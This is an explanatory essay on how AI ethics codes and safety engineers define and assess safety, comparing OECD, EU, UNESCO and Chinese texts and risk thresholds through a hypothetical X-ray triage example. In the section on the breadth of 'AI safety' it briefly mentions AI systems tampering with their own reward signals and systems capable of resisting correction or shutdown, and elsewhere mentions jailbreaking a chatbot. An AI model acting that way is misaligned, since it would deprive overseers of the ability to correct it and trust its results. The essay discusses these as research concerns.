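# Safety as a principle of AI ethics and how it is assessed

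## What do AI ethics codes mean by a safe system?

Most codes of AI ethics include safety as a principle. These codes are short public documents in which governments, international bodies, companies or professional associations set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Very few are legally binding. The wording of the safety principle varies, but its core meaning hardly changes. An AI system (software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions) should work reliably, withstand attack, and not cause harm that someone could reasonably have prevented.

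Ethicists call the duty behind this principle non-maleficence, which means doing no harm. The term comes from medical ethics, where it is paired with beneficence, the duty to do good. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019), a chronological list of codes, opens with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Real codes place the duty on the people responsible for the machine. In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and a co-author rewrote Asimov's first law to forbid humans to deploy a robot unless the people and the robot, working together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety. A year later a group convened by the EPSRC, a British public research funder, drafted the principle that robots are products and that their designers should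 use processes that assure safety and security. An inspector can assess compliance by examining the manufacturer's process.

### How common the principle is

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) read 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found non-maleficence in 60 of them. They counted safety under that heading, together with security, precaution, prevention and bodily or mental integrity, so the figure does not measure safety alone. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and responsibility in 60. Beneficence appeared in only 41. Jobin and colleagues suspect that negativity bias, the human tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones, explains part of the gap between non-maleficence and beneficence.

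In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) coded a smaller set of 36 documents in finer detail. They found a theme of safety and security in 29 documents (81%), safety itself in 22 (61%), security in 24 (67%), predictability in four (11%), and "security by design" (building protection in from the start) in three (8%). Because the documents containing safety or security all fall within the 29, at least 17 of the 22 that ask for safety also ask for security.

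In 2023, Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues published *Worldwide AI ethics*, a later and larger count covering 200 documents. A merged category of reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness came second, after transparency, and appeared in 78% of them. The three totals (71%, 81% and 78%) are similar, but each team defined its category differently, so they can't be used to show a trend. The samples also lean towards rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read, and no African or South American country had a code of its own in that sample.

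AI ethics codes agree that systems should be safe but disagree considerably about what that requires. Jobin and colleagues noticed a tension between avoiding harm under any circumstances and balancing risks against benefits. Most of the documents they reviewed either mention that people can use the same technology for good or bad purposes, or imply that some damage is unavoidable. If it is, developers should assess the risk, reduce it and settle in advance who is liable, which is a weaker requirement than "do no harm".

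### The basic terms

Comparing the codes requires a few terms, most of them from engineering. A hospital program that reads chest X-rays and decides which ones a doctor should see first can illustrate them. Harm is injury or damage to people, property, the environment or rights, for example when a patient with a collapsed lung dies while waiting for a doctor to see the scan. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as the program having marked that patient's scan as routine. A nurse who notices the patient gasping can still prevent the harm. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, so the hospital has to know both how often the program makes this mistake and how severe the resulting harm can be.

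A common reference for the other terms is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes most of its definitions from a technical specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The table lists these definitions, slightly shortened, each with a possible failure of the X-ray program.

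| Term | Meaning | A failure of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | The program crashes once a week on the hospital's usual scanner |
| Accuracy | How close results come to the true values, or to values that people accept as true | It misses 20 of every 100 collapsed lungs |
| Robustness | The ability to keep up a level of performance when circumstances vary | The hospital buys a new scanner and the errors double |
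| Security | Protection that keeps a system and its data confidential, intact and available by blocking unauthorised access and use | An intruder copies patients' scans, or alters them |
| Resilience | The ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event | A power cut puts the program out of action for three days |

Some of these properties overlap. NIST treats resilience as part of security, which also covers avoiding, resisting and responding to attacks. A robust system should also keep potential harm to people small in unexpected settings, even if it can no longer do its job well. Improving accuracy may reduce robustness, and vice versa.

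By one definition, a safe system does not, under defined conditions, enter a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. This definition concerns hazards, so the X-ray program fails it as soon as it files the urgent scan as routine, whether or not the nurse steps in. The result also depends heavily on how the conditions are defined, and a developer who defines them narrowly can more easily call the system safe. Safety engineers often define safety instead as freedom from intolerable risk of harm. This sets a threshold for risk, so a system can count as safe and still hurt someone.

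### The OECD clause, piece by piece

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, contains the fullest short statement of the principle. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments, and leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024. OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, but the organisation expects governments that adhere to them to do their best to carry them out.

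Under Principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety", AI systems should have all three qualities "throughout their entire lifecycle". They should "function appropriately" and should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks in "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions".

The OECD defines the lifecycle as running from planning and design through data collection, model building, testing, release, operation and monitoring to retirement, and developers may repeat phases. A developer cannot meet this obligation just by passing a test at release, because users and data change and some systems keep adapting after deployment. The obligation also extends to retirement. For example, a hospital that switches off its X-ray program still needs a way to find urgent scans the same day.

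Normal use is what the developer intended. Foreseeable misuse is use the developer did not intend but could have expected, such as doctors letting the program dismiss scans when it was meant only to sort them. In another principle, 1.2, the OECD distinguishes intentional misuse, unintentional misuse and use outside the intended purpose, categories it added in 2024 with systems that generate text and images in mind. Adverse conditions include things no user chose, such as corrupted data or a failing network. The word "foreseeable" excuses developers from guarding against misuse that nobody could have expected. This gives little protection to developers of general-purpose chatbots, because people ask these systems for almost anything, and after a year on the market little misuse is still unforeseeable. "Foreseeable" does not clearly apply to "other adverse conditions", so on a literal reading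 developers must prepare for freak events too.

Under the OECD clause, a system should function appropriately and should not pose unreasonable risks. The first requirement concerns reliability and the second concerns safety, and a system can meet one without meeting the other. The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk will remain, but the OECD does not say how much.

Paragraph (b), on intervention, reflects the 2024 revision. Developers and operators should have mechanisms in place, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely decommission a system if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way. Operators therefore need not wait for an injury before intervening. Overriding a system means cancelling or reversing a particular output or action, repairing it means correcting the fault and keeping the system, and decommissioning it means withdrawing it permanently.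 Intervention is possible only if someone is watching the system, recognises the behaviour as undesired, and has the authority and technical means to stop it.

Principle 1.4 describes the result but doesn't specify who must produce it or how. In 2024 the OECD expanded its text on traceability and risk management and moved it to principle 1.5, on accountability. There the OECD asks "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, to apply systematic risk management at each phase, according to their role and their ability to act. An assessor therefore needs both principles.

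### How other codes word the same demand

Some six weeks before the OECD acted, an expert group appointed by the European Commission had published guidelines of its own. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) contain seven requirements, one of which is "technical robustness and safety". PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, a commentary that connects the guidelines to European data protection law, lists its four parts:

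- resilience to attack and security;
- a fallback plan and general safety;
- accuracy;
- reliability and reproducibility.

A fallback plan sets out what happens when something goes wrong, for instance that the system stops and hands the task to a person. Reproducibility means that the system behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. Without it, an outside tester cannot confirm what the developer reports. The European guidelines' most distinctive choice is to include accuracy, which the OECD's clause does not mention. Under the guidelines, a system that gives too many wrong answers has a safety problem even if it never breaks down and nobody attacks it.

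The expert group also set two levels of strictness. As PANELFIT quotes the text, developers should minimise "unintentional and unexpected harm" and prevent "unacceptable harm". The OECD has a single threshold, "unreasonable". The European version is closer to how engineers work, since they usually accept a small rate of minor faults and rule out certain outcomes altogether, but someone has to decide which harms are unacceptable. The group also asked developers to allow for other agents, "human and artificial", that might act against the system. This is an ordinary concern now that companies run large numbers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps by using tools such as a browser), though it may have seemed remote in 2019. In July 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a checklist that developers use to assess themselves. Binding rules came later, with the EU's AI Act.

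UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021 and apply voluntarily, draws the clearest distinction between safety and security in these texts. It defines safety risks as "unwanted harms" and security risks as "vulnerabilities to attack". The two can occur together, because an attack on a vulnerable system can cause harm. If an intruder alters the X-ray program so that it hides collapsed lungs, the hospital has had both a security failure and a safety failure.

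On paper, UNESCO's threshold is the strictest of the group. It asks actors to avoid both kinds of risk and to address, prevent and eliminate them throughout the life cycle, without limiting this to "unreasonable" or "unacceptable" risks. Taken literally, this would rule out every system in use, because each carries some remaining risk. UNESCO does not seem to intend this, because elsewhere in the document it speaks of "adequate measures" to mitigate risks and says that conflicts between principles call for a judgement of proportionality in context. It is firmer that a human should make the final determination where an effect is irreversible or hard to reverse, or where life and death are at stake.

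The Asilomar principles, published in January 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, are older and shorter than any of these. Conn (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the same institute, sets out the sixth of the 23 principles, under which an AI system should be safe and secure throughout its "operational lifetime" and people should be able to verify this "where applicable and feasible". An operational lifetime is shorter than the OECD's lifecycle, since it begins only when the system goes into service. But the OECD and UNESCO safety clauses do not include the requirement that people be able to verify safety. Conn draws a comparison with new cars, which have to pass safety tests before they satisfy either regulators or the public. The qualifier "where applicable and feasible" weakens the requirement, since comparable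 tests did not exist for most AI systems when the principle was written.

China's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, issued in September 2021 by an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology, approaches safety through human control. Its norm on controllability and trustworthiness is the nearest counterpart to the OECD's clause on intervention. Under this norm, people keep the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction with an AI system or stop the system at any time. They can exercise these rights without showing undue harm or even undesired behaviour. Under the norms, developers should also make their systems more resilient, adaptable and resistant to interference, which is close to what European and American texts call robustness. Chinese commonly uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security,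 so readers often have to tell from context which of UNESCO's two kinds of risk a sentence is about.

Company codes tend to be shorter and easier to change. Google's 2018 list, as Robohub records it, had seven principles, and the third was "Be built and tested for safety". In February 2025 Google replaced the list with three broader commitments: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Safety now comes under the second, where Google promises rigorous design, testing, monitoring and safeguards against unintended or harmful outcomes. The mention of monitoring brings the text closer to the OECD's lifecycle approach. Google also dropped its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons.

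### Whose harm counts, and which kinds

A tester looks for the harms that a code names, so the code's definition of harm determines much of what an assessment can find. Jobin and colleagues report that codes mostly use "harm" to mean discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily harm. They cite eight documents for bodily harm, seven for discrimination and seven for privacy, but only two for psychological harm, two for economic harm and one for emotional harm. These are small numbers out of 84 documents, which suggests that most codes use the word "harm" without specifying what it covers.

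Whether a safety assessment covers discrimination depends on how a code classifies it. The OECD and the European expert group both treat discrimination as a matter of fairness, not safety. A recruitment program that runs without faults, resists attack and marks down women's applications could therefore pass a safety assessment under either code and fail only the fairness assessment, if anyone carries one out. The same program breaches UNESCO's more general rule that no person or community should suffer harm or subordination, "whether physically, economically, socially, politically, culturally or mentally". This list of harms is the broadest in the codes compared here and the hardest to test against, because there is no agreed measure of cultural or political harm, whereas injuries and deaths are comparatively easy to count.

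The European expert group addressed psychological harm more explicitly than NIST's definition of "safe" does. It required developers to protect "the physical and mental integrity of humans". NIST lists life, health, property and the environment, which covers mental illness only if the assessor reads "health" to include it. This difference matters little for a surgical robot, but for a chatbot that people confide in every night, it may determine whether the assessment includes the most likely harm.

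AI ethics codes differ on whether the environment belongs under safety. UNESCO includes it in its safety principle, which aims at "human, environmental and ecosystem safety and security", and the ISO and IEC definition that NIST uses includes it too. The OECD places environmental sustainability in its first principle, on growth and well-being. The European guidelines have a separate requirement for societal and environmental well-being, where the European Commission also mentions "other living beings", which hardly any other code does. The 2017 draft of the Montréal Declaration, a Canadian text that Robohub reproduces, went furthest in including non-human beings, calling for AI to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. Sustainability appeared in only 14 of the 84 documents in Jobin's survey.

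Some codes also do not protect everyone. The UK's EPSRC principles of 2010 rule out robots whose only or main purpose is to kill or injure people, but make an exception for "the interests of national security". By contrast, a House of Lords committee held in 2018 that no one should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

Harm to public information is the newest addition, and official texts increasingly disagree on whether to include it. In 2024 the OECD brought misinformation into its principle on robustness, security and safety (principle 1.4) by adding a third paragraph. This paragraph asks for mechanisms, where technically feasible, to strengthen the integrity of information while respecting freedom of expression. NIST reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, instructed the institute to remove references to misinformation, to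 diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework.

NIST had not published the revised framework by early December 2026. Its main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, described the 2023 version as under revision in June, and its general topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), last edited on 30 September 2026, listed the framework under its existing name. The definition of "safe" mentions none of the three subjects on the White House list, so an edit that followed the instruction would leave it unchanged. For a developer who follows both documents, a chatbot that invents news stories may still be a safety problem under the OECD's principle and a subject the American framework does not mention.

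## Is a reliable AI system a safe one?

Codes of AI ethics, including the European guidelines, often put reliability and safety under one heading. This reflects an old engineering assumption that if nothing fails, nobody gets hurt. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has studied accidents in software-controlled systems for decades, replaces that assumption with the rule that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

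### Leveson's argument

Leveson defines reliability much as NIST does, but as a probability. A component fails when it does not meet its specification. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. This is stricter than freedom from intolerable risk, but the argument works with either definition. Engineers judge reliability against a specification and safety by what happens to people and property, so the two judgements can differ whenever the specification is wrong or incomplete. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

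Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Unfolding its landing legs during the descent produced brief false signals, which engineers knew about and considered normal. The software team was told to treat such a signal as a sign of touchdown, so the program shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications, so making either more reliable would not have saved the mission. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and thinks such accidents are becoming more common as designs grow too complicated for anyone to think through every combination of parts.

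A system can also be safe when its parts are unreliable. Engineers often design machines to fail into a harmless state. For example, a train's brakes can be built to clamp shut when they lose air pressure. Human unreliability can help too, and Leveson points to the many operators who prevented an accident by ignoring a procedure that didn't fit the situation.

A system can be reliable as a whole and still be unsafe. A chemical plant, for example, can produce its chemicals without interruption for years while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse.

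Two hypothetical hospitals use a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. At Hospital A, the specification requires a warning on the screen in the radiology office within a minute, and the program has met it every time for a year. Then the hospital closes the office at night, and the night doctor works from a computer that doesn't show the warnings. At 2 a.m. the program flags a scan on time, which keeps its record perfect, but nobody sees the warning until 7 and the patient dies.

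Hospital B's program misses one collapsed lung in five and crashes every week. But the hospital lets it move scans only forward in the queue, and a doctor reads every scan within fifteen minutes of its arrival, whatever the program does. As long as fifteen minutes is soon enough, the program's errors hurt nobody. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on hidden risks in AI systems, proposes that a safer system still makes errors, but people can see, contest, contain and recover from them. Hospital B comes close to meeting this standard.

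### Safety belongs to the whole system

If the hospitals swapped programs, A would still be dangerous at night and B would still be safe. The danger at A comes from the combination of program, screens, staff and opening hours, so testing the model (the trained component inside the program) on its own could not reveal it. This is why Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its users, procedures and setting.

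It also means that safety can change while the software stays the same. If the doctors at Hospital B come to trust the program and start skimming the scans it ranks low, its misses begin to matter. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a real case of such over-reliance. In May 2016 a Tesla with Autopilot switched on failed to brake for a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing lorry. Missing the lorry was therefore arguably not a failure in Leveson's sense, just as it isn't a failure when brakes can't stop a car in time. The investigators also found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

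Organisations can go wrong in the same way. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people, after it left the dock with its bow doors open. The crew member who should have closed them was asleep, and the captain had no indicator light to show whether they were shut. But a sister ship had once crossed safely with its doors open. The *Herald* was also sailing fast in shallow water, and its undivided car deck let the water run to one side. Leveson argues that the people who decided on ship design, harbour design and timetables each acted sensibly on what they knew, but none of them could see how their decisions would combine.

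In February 2025 Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied this argument to one of the field's most prominent documents, the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published the week before. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects to the report's definition of safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". The report's glossary describes a system as one or more models plus parts such as user interfaces and content filters, and leaves out the people who use them. This also obscures remedies such as training staff, changing a procedure or banning a use. The report warns that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, which Dobbe reads as a finding about the reliability of models. Further training and filters may improve that reliability, but they can't establish safety by themselves. Airlines, for example, can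 use imperfect AI weather forecasts because pilots have live measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

This is a good criticism of the definition but a little harsh on the report. As Dobbe acknowledges, the definition also mentions malicious use and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings, and the report recommends system safety methods, though not in its summary. Dobbe's boldest conclusion, that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, does not follow from Leveson's argument alone. If no model is safe in isolation, nobody can certify one for every use at once, but a hospital might still build a safe system around it. Dobbe also argues that these models are too complex and too poorly understood for engineers to do this well, and that simpler models would often suit safety-critical work better. Whether this is true will depend on the task.

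Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, extend the point to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common performance score.) They argue that a good score, even on a safety or fairness benchmark, describes a component, and that such scores are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the airliner. The airliner's version had important differences, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

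*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop, records that participants had no single definition of safety but agreed that it depends on context. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but can do real harm in the home of someone who needs assistance.

### Doing the job and avoiding the harm

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up what a system is for with what it must not do. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, separates them with an example from self-driving cars. The system requirement describes the car's job, which is to get into the right lane for an upcoming turn. The matching safety requirement describes a harm to avoid: the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared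 (for braking, about 7 km/h every second). A car that cuts in front of a lorry to make its turn meets only the system requirement, while one that stays in its lane and misses the turn meets only the safety requirement.

Leveson makes the same distinction between requirements, which come from a system's mission, and constraints, which limit the acceptable ways of achieving that mission. Not building the system may be the surest way to respect a constraint. Constraints can also conflict. For example, the doors of an automated train must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency.

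Khlaaf mainly criticizes alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. For Khlaaf, alignment is a system requirement, because it concerns whether the system does what people want. Safety work has to consider the harm a system can cause while doing what people want. Dobbe gives the example of facial recognition, which becomes more dangerous to a persecuted group as it becomes more accurate. Unlike in the Mars lander case, someone intends the harm here, but in both cases the technology works as specified.

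If developers wrote a complete and correct list of safety constraints into the specification, a system that reliably met it would be safe by definition, but nobody knows how to tell when such a list is complete. Khlaaf expects unexplored harms to emerge even from well-meant specifications. General-purpose chatbots are harder to specify because their developers have not settled what the chatbots are supposed to do. Leveson points out that nothing counts as a failure where nobody has stated or assumed any requirements, so calling such a chatbot "reliable" means little until someone specifies the task and the conditions. Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use, much as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design and not vehicles in general.

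### When reliability is a good substitute

Developers can measure a model's reliability before they know where customers will use it, which is a large practical advantage. Dobbe acknowledges this, and also that people hope reliability will serve as a proxy for safety. In the 2020 chapter *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson writes that component reliability was a convenient proxy for safety in simple electromechanical machines, because broken parts caused most of their accidents.

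NIST goes further and makes validity and reliability the base of all the other qualities in its framework. This is compatible with Leveson's view because NIST is describing trustworthiness, which includes being useful. For example, a self-driving car that never moves is very safe, but it isn't trustworthy as transport.

Some organisational researchers have argued for a closer link between reliability and safety. They studied "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous operations with what the researchers regard as few accidents. They credited this record to habits such as a culture of reliability and extensive use of backups. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that these organisations have unusually favourable conditions. Their staff understand the technology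 almost completely, safety is their main goal, at least in peacetime, and they leave enough slack to correct mistakes, as air traffic controllers do by keeping aircraft far apart. Few AI products meet these conditions, because their developers can't fully explain how the models work and most companies sell them for some purpose other than safety.

Still, reliability is a better proxy for safety when fewer safeguards stand between a model's output and harm. Hospital B could tolerate a poor program because a doctor read every scan. When a company lets an agent send payments without review, a more reliable model directly reduces losses.

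### Where safety ends and security begins

Security raises a similar problem of definition. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. Safety means avoiding unintended harm, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, while security means withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A car that is safe in normal traffic can still be open to remote hacking, and a medical program that is secure against data theft can be unsafe because it is biased.

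Their comparison with sending a message shows why the distinction matters. To catch accidental errors, such as those caused by noise on the line, a sender can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver computes again and compares. A checksum doesn't stop an attacker, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To stop the attacker, sender and receiver need a code that depends on a secret key.

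Lin and colleagues describe both attacks that cause accidents and safety flaws that can help attackers, who may exploit a model's known biases to spread disinformation. The word "unintended" is also ambiguous. Dobbe objects that once developers know about a malfunction, they can foresee the harm even if it surprises the user, so they should be responsible for preventing it.

Khlaaf instead defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings. The two approaches classify one of the most common problems with chatbots differently. If a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a bomb, the approach based on intent counts this as a security failure, because someone deliberately got around the safeguards. Under Khlaaf's definition, it is mainly a safety failure, because the harm falls on the outside world. Khlaaf therefore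 argues that people who probe language models for harmful outputs are doing safety work, even though they borrowed the name "red teaming" from security.

Leveson doubts that intent matters much for preventing harm. Her example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges by making them spin too fast. An operator's mistake or a software error could have caused the same damage, and a mechanical speed limiter would protect against all three. Her argument is convincing for physical limits, which work whatever the cause, but weaker for safeguards like a checksum, which an intelligent opponent can study and defeat. An assessor therefore needs to check whether each safeguard would still work against someone trying to get round it.

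*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that safety and security differ in scope: safety concerns the whole system and involves accountability to society, while security concerns a boundary drawn by a policy's owner, often around a single component. By that test, much of what AI companies' frameworks and recent laws call safety is security, because it checks whether a model stays inside limits that its developer chose. Such limits can still reduce risk, for instance by keeping a model away from dangerous tools. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and refocused it on national security and crime.

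### How wide is "AI safety"?

The history of the term "AI safety" explains some of the disagreement. According to Lin and colleagues, the term became prominent from the mid-2000s among people worried about future machines more capable than humans. In 2016, the widely cited paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* focused on accidents in machine learning. By 2025, the International AI Safety Report was using the term to cover almost any serious harm from AI, including deliberate misuse.

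In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that public debate has tied the term "AI safety" too closely to existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They fear that this shuts out researchers who work on safety for other reasons, gives the public a false picture of the field, and makes people who doubt the existential risk resist safety measures in general. To see what the field studies, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383. When they sorted these by type of risk, the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which are largely problems of reliability and robustness. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems that tamper with their own reward signals,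 and included the few papers on existential risk.

The review shows that safety research is broader than its public image, but the review's method favours that result. One of the three search terms for safety was "robust", which brings in papers on robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out most preprints and online forums, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. A count of papers can't show which risks are largest, and the two researchers don't use theirs for that. They say that existential risk still deserves research.

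Kroll and colleagues reject the existential framing altogether, because they think it draws attention to hypothetical inventions and away from the people, incentives and organisations that cause harm now. The worry about attention is reasonable, but ruling out a danger because the system does not exist yet fits poorly with safety engineering, which tries to remove hazards before anyone builds the machine. Leveson's definition of an accident also sets no upper limit on the size of the loss. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh find that research on present and future risks already shares many problems, among them corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Hospitals already need corrigibility in case an X-ray program is faulty, and it would matter far more in a system capable of resisting people.

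## How safe is safe enough?

Even a hospital where attentive doctors oversee the X-ray program will sometimes find a collapsed lung too late. Every useful system carries some risk, so anyone who calls one safe has decided, openly or not, how much risk to accept. Ethics codes offer little help with that decision beyond words such as "unreasonable" and "undue".

Safety engineers define safety as freedom from intolerable risk. This definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which international standards bodies follow when they write about safety in product standards. The guide defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". Two countries could therefore agree on every measurement of the X-ray program and still disagree about whether it is safe. Testing the program can show how often it causes harm and how severe the harm is, but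 not how much harm people are willing to accept.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI governance has mostly skipped this step. They distinguish risk tolerance, how much risk a society or a person will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone has to act. Other industries have developed several ways of turning a tolerance into a threshold.

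### Ways of setting a threshold

Regulators can fix a maximum failure rate in advance. In the US and Europe, makers of large airliners must show that each potentially catastrophic failure condition will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from accident records. Airliners used to have roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of that rate. The rules allow less severe failures to happen more often.

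Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis, recommended that nuclear power expose nobody to a yearly chance of death above about one in 10,000, roughly the risk that people accept in routine living. His design target was about one in 100 million. Engineers who build emergency shut-off systems use four bands, called safety integrity levels. The lowest level allows a system to fail up to once in every ten times it is needed, and the highest allows at most one failure in 10,000.

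A fixed rate makes it clear whether a system is safe enough, and it stays the same when safety becomes expensive. But it only works if people can estimate the system's actual rate. Khlaaf points out that engineers developed such figures for hardware, which breaks at random and at a measurable rate, whereas software fails because of design flaws. Aviation regulators assess software by how rigorously its developers wrote and checked it, rather than by a failure rate.

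British safety law instead requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case about a miner who died when a tunnel collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Britain's Health and Safety Executive adds outer limits. It normally regards a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, which matches Starr's upper bound, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, employers must keep looking for reasonably practicable improvements, so a system that was acceptable last year stops being acceptable when somebody invents a cheap safeguard. This test is hard to apply because someone has to put a price on an injury, and the developer usually knows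 more than the inspector about what a safeguard costs.

When a machine takes over a person's job, its safety can be compared with that of the person. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. Careful and competent drivers are safer than average ones, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A self-driving car with a lower crash rate than ordinary traffic may therefore still fall short of the Act's standard.

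Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a safety standard, at least for military systems. They argue that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do, and that flawed comparisons with humans have already been used to excuse unreliable self-driving cars. This is a good reason not to rely on the comparison alone. But the alternative to a self-driving car is a human driver, so a regulator who ignores how often people crash can't account for the deaths that refusing to approve self-driving cars would cause.

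The most permissive rule is that benefits should outweigh harms. Drug regulators approve medicines with serious side effects on this basis. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, similarly aims for its models to do the world more good than harm. This kind of rule sets no limit on harm, since a large enough benefit could justify almost anything. The people who are harmed also may not be the ones who benefit.

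### One program, several verdicts

An invented example shows how far these rules can diverge. A hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, and its staff decide which ones a doctor sees first. For every 1,000 scans, two patients are injured because the doctor saw the scan too late. A new program, trained mostly on adult scans, would halve that rate for adults but double it for children.

| Patients | Scans a year | Injuries with staff sorting | Injuries with the program sorting |
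|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90,000 | 180 (2 per 1,000) | 90 (1 per 1,000) |
| Children | 10,000 | 20 (2 per 1,000) | 40 (4 per 1,000) |
| All | 100,000 | 200 (2 per 1,000) | 130 (1.3 per 1,000) |

If the hospital allows at most 1.5 injuries per 1,000 scans, the program meets the limit overall but exceeds it for children, while the staff exceed it for both children and adults. The hospital can't use a fixed limit to choose between two options that both exceed it. If it applied the limit strictly to each group, neither the program nor the staff could sort the children's scans.

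Under ALARP, the hospital can't use the program as proposed, because it could make an obvious and nearly free improvement by letting the program sort the adults' scans and leaving the children's to the staff. That brings the total down to 110. If retraining the program on children's scans would cost £300,000 and bring their rate down to one per 1,000, it would prevent ten more injuries a year, at £30,000 per injury counting only the first year. The hospital would have to pay for the retraining unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

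The program does better than the existing staff overall but worse for children. If careful and competent staff would cause only 1.2 injuries per 1,000 scans, the program would fail on the total too, even though it would injure 70 fewer people a year than the existing staff do. The Automated Vehicles Act's wording on careful and competent drivers doesn't mention separate groups of road users, so the same ambiguity between the total and separate groups could arise on the roads.

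The program spares 90 adults from injury but injures 20 more children. If the hospital only weighs benefits against harms, the program passes unless the hospital counts a child's injury as more than four and a half times as bad as an adult's. How long the injuries last may also matter. Starr described a way of valuing risk in which one person disabled for a year is a greater loss than 365 people disabled for a day each. On that view, lasting damage to 20 children could easily outweigh an extra day in bed for 90 adults.

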